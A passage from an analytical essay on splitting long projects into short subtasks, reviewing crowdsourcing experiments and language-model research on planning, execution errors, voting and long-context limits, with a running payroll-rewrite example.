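The experienced workers had short stints too, which suggests that the ordinary workers' main problem wasn't how briefly they were involved. Skill and shared context probably mattered more. When only five people work on three tasks, each may see a large share of the pieces and learn what the others mean by them. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of skill and shared context. The tasks were also small, so it is weak evidence about a project like the payroll rewrite, where even an experienced worker could see only a fraction of the pieces.

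The requester's interventions can support either side of the argument. Deleting a circular branch may take the requester only a minute, which counts against the claim that planning must take a long time. But even a requester who works very few hours is still a central planner, because they know what the whole project is for and can look at the whole tree.

### Planning built into a workflow

Turkomatic's workers planned the work for each request while doing it. A programmer can instead design a workflow before any request arrives, deciding what the stages are, what each worker sees and how the results fit together. Workers may then complete a project they couldn't have planned.

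Nathan Hahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented the Knowledge Accelerator in 2016. This crowdsourcing system produces articles that answer questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. Some workers look for good web pages, some extract useful passages, and others group the passages by topic or find pictures. According to *Crowd-augmented cognition* (2016), each job paid $1 for five to ten minutes, and no person oversaw the work.

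A program called Alloy does part of the grouping. Workers name some categories and give examples, the program sorts the other passages into those categories, and workers then deal with those it couldn't place. The system uses the resulting groups to hand out further jobs and to structure the article.

The crowd wrote articles on 11 questions. Spice (2016, *Big Thinking in Small Pieces*) reports that paid reviewers rated these articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, which included the top five Google results and some pages by well-known experts. Travel was the exception, perhaps because travel sites are a big business and already good. An article cost about $100. At a dollar a job, that is roughly a hundred jobs and 8 to 17 hours of work, all done by people who weren't following the whole article.

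The reviewers were crowd workers judging how useful the articles were, so the ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. The comparison also doesn't show whether splitting the work helped or hurt, because it didn't include articles by individuals who had spent the same 8 to 17 hours on one question.

Still, this is a counterexample to the claim that some person must keep the whole project in view. The researchers had planned the stages but not the articles. The outline of each article came from the material that workers found, and only the software that sorted passages by topic dealt with all of it. This is easier with how-to advice than with most work, because the parts hardly interact. A bad tip about chemical cleaners doesn't spoil the section on plungers, whereas a wrong date format in the payroll program can break the pension module.

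One of the Knowledge Accelerator's designers, Aniket Kittur, worked on a simpler system called CrowdForge in 2011. One worker outlined an article, others each contributed a single fact under a heading, and a third group turned the facts into paragraphs. Five articles about New York City each required an average of 36 jobs and cost an average of $3.26. Raters gave them 4.01 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.75 for articles each written by one person for about the same total payment. The individuals' articles were 40% shorter, so part of the difference in ratings may be because few people will write a long article for three dollars.

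CrowdForge left some of the planning until run time, and that planning was a weak point. In one of the articles, a bad outline damaged everything that followed. The researchers therefore tried having workers combine three outlines into one. In head-to-head comparisons on a different topic, raters preferred the merged outline 61% of the time. Merging can keep the best parts of several plans, unlike a vote, which can only choose one as it stands. But the raters judged only the outlines, so a merged outline might still have led to a worse article.

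A harder test was to turn a scientific paper into a news story. The researchers worked out the structure with two professional journalists and had to try several versions of some steps. Reading the paper and naming its most important point proved too big a job for the workers. They did better when shown the abstract and an example of an abstract and opening paragraph from another story. The final workflow had 31 kinds of subtask and cost about $100 to run once. The workers' summaries all left out an important finding, that it is very hard to predict which songs become popular, although the paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed it too.

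Whoever designs a workflow like this must know the type of work well, and may spend far longer on the design than any worker spends on a job. The design time matters less if the workflow is used often. If it takes 500 hours to design and produces 1,000 articles, the design adds half an hour to each. A company that rewrites its payroll program once would spend all 500 hours on a single project, and couldn't use failures in early runs to improve the workflow.

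Some workflows succeed even where the pieces depend on each other. *CrowdIA* (2018) describes a pipeline for solving mysteries from a set of documents, in which each worker receives a "context slice" containing part of the information. Crowds solved two mysteries and were one step away from solving a third. Li and North (2019) then studied how mistakes spread from one step of such a pipeline to the next, using 325 workers and a fictional terrorist plot. The amount and quality of the information workers received affected how well they did. Li and North suggested adding a path from the overall picture back to the details to refine the crowd's conclusions.

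### When the plan has to change

Writing an article about drains involves the same stages whatever the workers discover, but in many projects a discovery changes what remains to be done. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into planned sequences of linked tasks and handovers. Members of the same group then tried flash teams on more open-ended goals. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues report in *Flash Organizations* that the teams kept failing because nobody could fully split such goals into tasks in advance.

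Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six teams that followed workflows to develop websites. The workflows helped people coordinate but often prevented them from changing the plan when the work called for it. The researchers argued that every sufficiently complex goal requires such changes, so a better fixed workflow wouldn't solve the problem. That claim rests partly on older research about organisations, and six teams doing one kind of work can't establish something so general. But the teams do show how a workflow can hinder competent people, since an experienced web developer may know what has gone wrong with a plan and still have no way to add the missing step.

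Valentine and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed sequence with what they called a flash organization, which has roles and a hierarchy. A leader defines the roles, and software hires freelancers to fill them, usually within 15 minutes. Any member can copy the current plan, change its tasks, teams or roles, and submit the new version to the person one level up, who accepts or rejects it.

Three leaders from outside the research team each had six weeks to complete a project. A medical student wanted an app that lets ambulance crews send reports ahead to the hospital. A team of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a web portal for planning workshops with clients. All three were satisfied with the results, which expert reviewers rated at least average for products of their kind.

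Together, the projects took 93 workers and 3,261 hours. The average project therefore needed about 1,100 hours, more than half a working year for one person, yet half of the 639 tasks took about three hours or less. The members made 566 changes to the plans along the way:

| Project | Cost | Changes | By the leader | By team leads | By other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | $46,191 | 335 | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0% |
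| Card game | $6,650 | 113 | 21.2% | 47.8% | 31.0% |
| Workshop portal | $36,604 | 118 | 66.9% | 17.9% | 15.3% |

Overall, team leads made 68% of the changes, leaders 22% and other workers 9%. (The paper's text swaps the last two figures, but the project-by-project numbers support this order.) The team leads were mostly freelancers, so people who had joined partway through and were close to the work did much of the planning.

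Some of the changes corrected oversights. Work on the ambulance app was well under way when several developers pointed out that they couldn't continue without a back end, the part of the system that stores and processes the data, so the leader hired three people to build one. Other changes addressed problems that were harder to foresee. When potential users tried an early version, they found that the design didn't suit the most serious injuries. The leader sketched a new one, and the team leads turned it into 15 more tasks.

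Integrating the work was a problem for the card game. Twelve poets wrote short verses for the cards, and the leaders then decided they wanted a consistent tone, so they hired another poet to review the verses and make them into a set. Someone reading all the verses could quickly notice that the tone varied, which a poet working on a few cards could hardly have known.

These projects count against the strictest version of the claim that splitting a task requires long-horizon competence. The leaders didn't foresee most of what their projects would require, and the projects succeeded because people could easily revise the plan. But they don't show that a series of strangers could have done the same, because each project had a leader who stayed for all six weeks and knew what the product was for. Workers averaged 35 hours each, and leaders often rehired people who already knew the project because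 they needed less introduction. To find out how much this continuity mattered, a researcher could replace the leader every few hours while keeping the plan, the messages and the rest of the team.

Frequent changes also had drawbacks. Some workers wanted more careful planning at the start and fewer changes later. The workshop portal nearly exceeded its budget and schedule, and its teams had to settle for a less ambitious product. Valentine and colleagues expect conventional organisations to do better on work that relies on years of familiarity, such as changing Google's huge code base. The payroll rewrite is partly work of that kind, since much of the difficulty lies in understanding what the old program does and why.

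The portal project also gives two small examples of planning as a separate skill. The lead of the back-end team struggled to make a plan, so the project leader put another member in charge and asked the former lead to keep writing code. On the design team, the project leader disliked one designer's mock-ups but thought he led people well, so he made the designer team lead and gave his remaining design tasks to three others.

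## Language models tested on making plans and on following them

Researchers can separate planning from execution more cleanly with language models than they usually can with people, because they can give the same model the same project twice, which they can't do with a person. If they supply a correct plan and the model still fails, the failure is in execution. They can also keep the executor fixed and change who writes the plan. If planning is the main limit on long projects, a better planner should raise the success rate more than a better executor would.

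### A task with nothing left to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers name one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs.

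All seven models in the first test except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it gets n steps in a row right with probability p^n. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives

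n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, which is why Sinha and colleagues think that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

By the same formula, a model that lasts 15 turns has an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Qwen3-32B started near 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen. The researchers considered two causes, the growing length of the text and the mistakes in it, and separated them by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, though smaller ones had declined. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 for both large and small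 models. Earlier errors in the context make new ones more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, even when the text is full of mistakes.

Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without such reasoning, deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect. Splitting a task also removes those turns, because each new executor starts without seeing its predecessors' mistakes. This benefit doesn't depend on a skilled planner.

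Reasoning models also got much further in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up lists of up to 2,176 words correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 words for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 0.8 in place of 0.5, the formula implies about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,940 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their task is harsher than real work in one respect, because one mistake makes the total wrong and nothing alerts the model. An engineer on the payroll rewrite can run a test, see it fail and fix the code.

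### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. In an earlier study, reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at least 31 or 63 moves, and almost always failed with more. Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in execution, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong.

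In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length. In their system, MAKER, each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of another disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model replies with its move and the new position, which go into the next call.

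MAKER repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a call is right with probability p and that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99% accuracy per move, a system without voting has practically no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of three was enough in the real run because GPT-4.1 mini made mistakes on fewer than 1% of moves.

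Voting works only if the calls don't keep making the same mistake. MAKER therefore discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because Meyerson and colleagues had found that both are signs of confusion. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, partly because some calls misread which disk was on top of a peg. Mistakes can also spread from one step to the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax, points out that if an agent puts a product in the wrong category, it may then get the country, the rate and the exemptions wrong.

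The computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote, because long answers seldom match exactly. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on sums of many numbers. Voting would be even harder in the payroll rewrite, where two correct translations of a module could look quite different.

The researchers, not the models, decided that a subtask would be a single move, and they wrote the strategy into every prompt. The models often suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one. But the puzzle is exceptionally easy to hand over, because the next worker needs only the position of the 20 disks and the previous move, and nothing has to be integrated at the end. MAKER shows that short-horizon executors can carry out a very long chain of dependent steps, but not that they could have found the steps themselves.

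Meyerson and colleagues used multiplication to test whether models can find ways to split a problem themselves. One agent splits a problem into two simpler ones and describes how to combine the answers, and others vote on the proposed splits. The system then splits the new problems in the same way, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The models found these splits themselves, but people have taught ways of splitting up multiplication for centuries. The researchers call the results preliminary and leave open whether some important problems can't be split, or have splits that would take too much computation to find.

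### Agents that leave their own plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) let models write their own plans and then checked whether agents followed them. They used three open models and four benchmarks: household chores in ALFWorld, repairs to real programs in SWE-bench Verified, and website tasks in WebArena and Mind2Web. In one version, the agent received its plan as text but still chose one action at a time. In another, software enforced the plan by controlling which part the agent worked on next.

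Agents that had the plan only as text usually departed from it. Outside WebArena, between 12% and 45% of runs completed the planned steps in order, depending on the model and benchmark. (The paper's summary gives the lower figure as 22%, but its detailed results include 12%.) On ALFWorld, agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These figures are rough, because two people who checked 100 runs agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict. An agent may also have good reason to leave a bad plan.

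The software could enforce four planning modes. A predefined plan stays fixed, while a sequential plan changes after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. In search mode, the model writes several plans, carries out each one, and keeps the run that a judge rates best. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | Best single mode, enforced | Mode chosen by the model, enforced |
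|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% (search) | 72.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% (hierarchical) | 41.5% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 58.0% (search) | 46.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% (search) | 5.1% |

Because search mode gets several attempts, the researchers ran agents without a plan three times and had the same judge pick the best run. On ALFWorld, search still scored 12 to 38 points higher, depending on the model. DeepSeek also reached 84% there with a hierarchical plan, which doesn't use competing attempts. On some tasks, then, much of what looks like poor planning goes away when ordinary software keeps track of the plan.

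The models were bad at choosing among the modes. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, letting the model choose a mode for each task worked worse than using the best single mode for every task. The models' choices did not reliably work better than the same choices randomly shuffled among the tasks. Showing the models a few examples of good choices often helped, by up to 16 points on ALFWorld.

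Choosing modes better might not have helped much, however. On three of the benchmarks, retrying the best single mode three times worked about as well as picking the best mode for each task with hindsight. Choosing a mode is also a different skill from choosing subtasks, since a model could correctly pick the hierarchical mode and still divide the work in the wrong places.

The researchers also had a model grade the plans from 0 to 3. On ALFWorld, the grades barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). DeepSeek's text-only plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded about 91% of the time. A company that asked a similar model to approve the payroll plan might learn little about whether the plan would work.

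### Changing the planner or the executor

In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on shopping, map, course and recipe websites. They divided each agent into a planner that names the next subgoal, an actor that turns it into a click or some typing, and a memory manager that retrieves examples from earlier successful runs.

Using one model as both planner and actor more than tripled the success rate of the smallest model in the comparison, but added only about five points for the strongest. A stronger model may already keep track of the goal while choosing its clicks. The researchers then enlarged one part at a time and measured how steeply success rose with the logarithm of model size. It rose most steeply for the planner, so they concluded that planning is the main bottleneck.

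That conclusion is uncertain, because the actor's slope was three-quarters as steep as the planner's and each line is fitted to only four models. The planner's slope was even slightly steeper than the slope for enlarging all three parts together. The planner also sees every new screen and can revise its plan at every step, so it does much of the close-up work that a manager of the payroll rewrite would leave to others. We can therefore learn little from these results about planners that hand over hours of work at a time.

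Other researchers have compared plans by experts with plans by models. They use "skills", which are folders of written instructions for a kind of task, often with ready-made scripts. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people had selected and checked raised success considerably. The researchers also had a model write skills for a task without solving it, then gave them to a fresh agent. That agent did worse than one with no skills. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports a similar gap in financial analysis, although the models' own skills helped slightly in a smaller follow-up.

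| What changed | Effect on success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One model split into planner and actor: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3% to 40.6% | Wu and colleagues |
| The same split: GPT-4o | 20.4% to 44.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| The same split: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% to 40.7% | Wu and colleagues |
| Larger planner, actor or memory manager | slopes of 16.0, 12.0 and 5.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Human-checked skills instead of none | up 18.2 to 24.8 points | *SkillsBench* |
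| Model-written skills instead of none | down 8.1 to 11.5 points | *SkillsBench* |
| Model-written skills instead of none, finance follow-up | up 3.9 points | *Knowledge or Calculator?* |

Skills contain more than a way of splitting the work. They may warn about common mistakes or include a script that does a difficult calculation, so the gap between people and models can't all be due to planning.

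Instructions written by models seem more useful when a model has done the task first. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), a strong model attempted a set of tasks, and software turned its verified runs into skills. Weaker models then did better on the same tasks when given these skills, mostly on tasks the strong model had solved. Liu's relay of game-playing agents also suggests this, because notes improved when the writer could consult the full record. Nobody can finish the payroll rewrite before planning it, but one worker could translate a typical module from start to finish and then write instructions for the rest.

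### Learning long tasks from short ones

A planner that needs long-horizon competence might still learn it from short tasks. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks that followed the same decision rules and differed only in the number of actions required. Greater length alone made training unstable. On longer tasks, the agents had more chances to go wrong, and it was harder to work out which early decisions had led to success or failure.

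Letting the agent use larger actions that bundle several steps and dividing the goal into subgoals improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter versions of a task could often handle longer ones without further training.

This doesn't always happen. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned to complete four-step tasks perfectly but solved only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step ones. On eight-step tasks, its accuracy on each step after the fourth was 68.8% when all earlier steps were correct. At that accuracy, it would get all four remaining steps right about 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. Training directly on the longer tasks worked better.

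Training on longer tasks also has mixed effects. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that allowing more steps in training improved performance on AppWorld, where tasks can involve several apps, but reduced it on another benchmark.

In all of these tests, the decision rules for a long task are much like those for a short one. A year-long project also contains choices whose effects appear much later, such as the payroll program's salary format. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon in training can lose information that no amount of data or model capacity will restore. An agent trained only on the first month of such projects cannot learn which format causes trouble in the ninth month.

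### Why models fail on longer tasks

Researchers who read failed runs find mistakes in both planning and execution. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew longer, planning errors and forgetting became the main failures. This is consistent with the findings of Sinha and colleagues, who removed planning from their task.

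In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. That mistake was in choosing a plan or dividing the work in 24 runs, and in carrying out an action in 34. In the rest, it was elsewhere, such as in the original instructions or in misreading a result. Half of these mistakes came within the first 18% of the run. Claude labelled the mistakes, and the runs came from a handful of multi-agent systems, so the proportions may not hold for other systems.

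There are several explanations for why models do worse on longer tasks, and splitting helps with some more than others.

One is that every step carries some risk of a random mistake. MAKER shows how well splitting and voting can deal with such mistakes when the steps are small and uniform. But a constant error rate doesn't fit METR's data. With a constant rate, the task length at 80% success would be about a third of the length at 50%, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. Tasks of the same length probably differ a lot in difficulty, and voting helps little on a task that a model always fails.

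Long runs may also put models in unfamiliar situations, where they start to copy their own mistakes. Self-conditioning is direct evidence of this for models that answer immediately, but weaker evidence for models that reason first, since the effect vanished in the ones that Sinha and colleagues tested. Giving each subtask to a fresh copy should help both kinds of model, as long as the handover doesn't pass on the mistake.

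Longer tasks can't be harder only because their goals are vaguer and call for more judgement, as some people think, since models also do worse on longer sums, which are perfectly well defined. Accuracy also dropped sharply for the best reasoning models tested on *R-Horizon*, a benchmark that chains well-defined problems together. But these tests require little judgement, so they can't show that judgement is unimportant in real projects. Splitting a project doesn't remove the need for judgement, since someone still has to decide what each piece is for.

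Longer tasks may also require specialist knowledge that models lack. The gains from human-checked skills fit this explanation, and they suggest the knowledge can come from outside the model. A payroll expert could write down the usual mistakes in old programs without managing the rewrite or even seeing it.

Finally, models may manage their time badly. In R-Horizon's tests, models struggled to divide their reasoning among several problems. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), training on longer runs made agents more persistent, which helped on tasks that required recovering from errors. On easier tasks, the same agents kept changing programs that already worked and sometimes broke them.

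Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A supervisor with a simple time limit for each subtask could have stopped it much sooner, but to fix the mistake, someone would still have had to notice that the message had gone to the wrong person. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the run ended, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

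## How well a model can keep a whole project in view

Wang, Bai and colleagues found that models on longer tasks failed mainly through planning errors and forgetting. Forgetting can cause planning errors, because a model can't allow for a part of the project it has lost track of. A larger context window helps when the project is too big for the current one, but not when the model overlooks a fact already in the window, doesn't connect it with another, or needs a fact that nobody wrote down.

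Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the length of a task with the amount of text a model can read at once, or with a system's ability to keep information from one session to the next. Software can help a model with a small context window work through a long task by summarizing between steps, though this risks errors. Even with a huge window, a model may start every session without any information from the last one.

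### Projects larger than the window

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At ten tokens a line, a program of one million lines would come to ten million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model's context window as one million tokens, and Artificial Analysis lists the same figure for GPT-6 Astra. Either model could fit a tenth of that program in its context window at a time. The payroll program, at several hundred thousand lines, would still be several times too big, and the planner also needs room for the new code, the test results and its own reasoning.

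If context windows grew tenfold, price would be a minor obstacle. At the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, ten million tokens would cost $80 to read once and $2 to reread from a cache. It is less certain that the model would use all that text well.

### From finding one sentence to comparing every pair

Long-context degradation is the fall in a model's accuracy as the text it must use grows, even when the text fits in the context window. The simplest way to measure it is to hide one sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model to find it. RULER, a set of tests from 2024, includes "needle in a haystack" tasks of this kind. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that leading models now solve them reliably in texts of more than a million tokens.

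OpenAI's version of a test called MRCR is harder. A long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

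Such scores hold only for the lengths tested. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on a needle test partly because its window, and therefore its score curve, ended at 256,000 tokens. The decline beyond that point became visible only with GPT-5.4, which had a window of a million tokens.

Needle tests also overstate what a planner can do, because the question tells the model what to look for. In the payroll rewrite, the new salary record keeps only each person's current salary, while a back-pay rule in a distant module needs last April's salary. The planner has to notice that conflict without being asked about it. The two passages may share no distinctive words, and neither looks wrong by itself. *SCOUT* (2026) says near-perfect needle scores create an illusion that models have mastered long texts. It cites an earlier benchmark on which accuracy dropped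 sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the text only implied the key information.

Another test, GraphWalks, fills the window with a list of one-way links between points. The model must either name every point that links directly to a given one, or start at a point and follow links outward for several steps. Agentpedia, a website that quotes scores from Anthropic's system card, reports that in texts of up to a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at naming direct links and 79.4 at following chains, compared with 91.1 for chains at 256,000 tokens. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.3, 68.1 and 85.9 respectively. The relevant facts are scattered in both tasks, but to follow a chain the model has to work out from each fact what to look for next. These scores are hard to update because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a different test, ProgramBench,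 under long context.

Zhang and colleagues sort tests by how much of the text the answer depends on. A needle stays the same size however long the text is. In OOLONG, a test built on a long list of short entries, the model has to classify nearly every entry and combine the results, so the work grows in proportion to the length. The researchers added OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. With n entries there are

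n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. GPT-5 scored 44% on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens of text. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1% with only 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of what its window could hold.

OOLONG-Pairs is the closest of these tests to spotting that two distant design decisions conflict. But it has only 20 questions. Their answers are long lists, so GPT-5 may have failed partly because it had trouble writing them out. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier versions of the tasks, but every model's performance fell steeply as the tasks got harder.

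### What summaries and notes leave out

When an agent's context window fills up, the usual remedy is compaction. The scaffold has the model summarize its work so far, then replaces the full history with that summary. Zhang and colleagues note that this assumes the agent can safely forget some of the early details.

*MemReread* (2026) includes a test in which this assumption fails. The researchers spread facts through a long text and deliberately wait until the second half to reveal which earlier fact matters, so that a model can't watch for it from the start. A model that reads in order and keeps a running summary therefore has no basis for saving that fact and has lost it by the time its importance becomes clear. The paper proposes rereading the text in light of what the notes now contain. For the payroll planner, that would mean going back to the line about people hired on 29 February once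 someone starts the pension module.

OpenAI describes similar losses in programming, where a compaction can drop the reason a fix failed or the way a component behaves. In Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next. It can also search its earlier windows for requirements or test results that it left out of its notes. This helps when the model didn't predict what would matter later, but only if it decides to search.

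An agent's own reasoning can be worth keeping too. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which agents explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules without instructions. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the model's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. The better run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the software also compacts long conversations, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. But both runs used the same model, so much of what looked like an inability to work out the games was a loss of earlier work.

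Stronger models seem to get more out of their notes. When Anthropic had its models play Slay the Spire, a card game, access to memory files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This fits Liu's relay of game-playing agents, in which the two strongest models lost the smallest share of what they had learned.

### A planner that never reads the text

Zhang and colleagues built a system in which the main model, called the root, doesn't receive the text at all. The scaffold stores the text in a programming session and tells the root only how long it is, how it begins and how to get at the rest. The system then repeats these steps:

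1. The root writes a short program, for example to search the text for a word or cut it into 500 slices.
2. The program runs. It can call a fresh copy of a model on each slice and store the answers.
3. The root sees only the beginning and the length of whatever the program prints.
4. The root writes another program, or marks one of the stored results as the final answer.

The researchers call this a recursive language model, because the model can call itself on parts of its own input. Since the calls are part of a program, a single loop can start thousands of them, whereas an agent that has to write out each assignment separately can delegate only a few.

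The researchers compared this system with other ways of giving GPT-5 a long text. In the recursive versions, GPT-5 was the root model and called the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

| How GPT-5 got the text | Questions across 1,000 documents | Questions about a code base | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the window | 0% (too long) | 24% | 44% | 0.1% |
| Agent with keyword search | 51% | 22% | 38% | 24.7% |
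| Repeated summaries | 70.5% | 58% | 46% | 0.1% |
| Coding agent, text in files | 94% | 64% | 52% | 4.8% |
| Recursive, no further calls | 88% | 58% | 36% | 43.9% |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 91.3% | 62% | 56% | 58% |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 92% | 58% | 58% | 76% |

For questions that depended on a few documents out of a thousand, an ordinary coding agent with the text in files did as well as the recursive system. Keyword search did much worse on those questions. On OOLONG, it did slightly worse than reading the text directly, since a search can't narrow down the text when nearly every entry matters. OOLONG has only 50 tasks, though, so gaps of a few points there mean little. Summaries worked fairly well for questions about documents and code but were useless for comparing pairs. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, wrote those summaries, so better ones might have preserved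 more.

The recursive system had its clearest advantage in comparing pairs. The version without further calls already scored 43.9%, so much of the gain came from running code over the text. On both OOLONG tests, a root that had seen only fragments of the text did better than the same model with all of it in its context window. This is good evidence that a planner doesn't need the whole text in view. However, the root was given each question, and a planner on a real project has to come up with many of the questions itself.

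The root also has to split the work well, and it sometimes failed to. LongCoT-mini is a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, and its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93%. But its score fell from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% in computer science. With hints about how to split the problems, those scores rose to 32% and 46%. The same model carried out the pieces both times, so better planning probably explains most of the gain.

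On OOLONG, the root often recovered from a bad first split, but the first split still affected the final result. Adding worked examples to the root's instructions improved its first split and its overall score, even when they came from an unrelated task.

Splitting a task further can worsen results if the root makes mistakes. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, often wrote programs with syntax errors, and more levels meant more programs that could contain them. Its OOLONG score fell from 48% with one level of calls to 26% with two. Costs are also unpredictable. The median recursive run with GPT-5 cost less than giving GPT-5 the text directly, but the average run cost more because the model had trouble finding an answer in a few of them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the results with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, in which the models made redundant calls, broke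 the required format and used enormous numbers of tokens.

### What comes back from a subtask

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a related design in which a model calls itself on subproblems. Each call pauses the current context and starts a child in a fresh one that contains only the subproblem. When the child finishes, the scaffold adds its answer to the parent's context and throws away everything else the child wrote. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) examines how models learn to work this way, reading only the active context at each step.

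This keeps contexts short and stops a child's intermediate mistakes from influencing later work, as they do in self-conditioning. It also discards anything the child found but wasn't asked about, and Newman's objection is based on that kind of discovery. If the agent on the tax module returns only finished code, the planner gets no information about the two date formats.

The planner could ask every worker to report anything surprising, but the reports would take up space in its context window. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If a thousand subagents each sent a report of 1,000 tokens (about two pages), the reports would fill its whole window. The planner would have to summarize or search the reports, and would again risk missing the one that mattered.

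### Knowing what to look up

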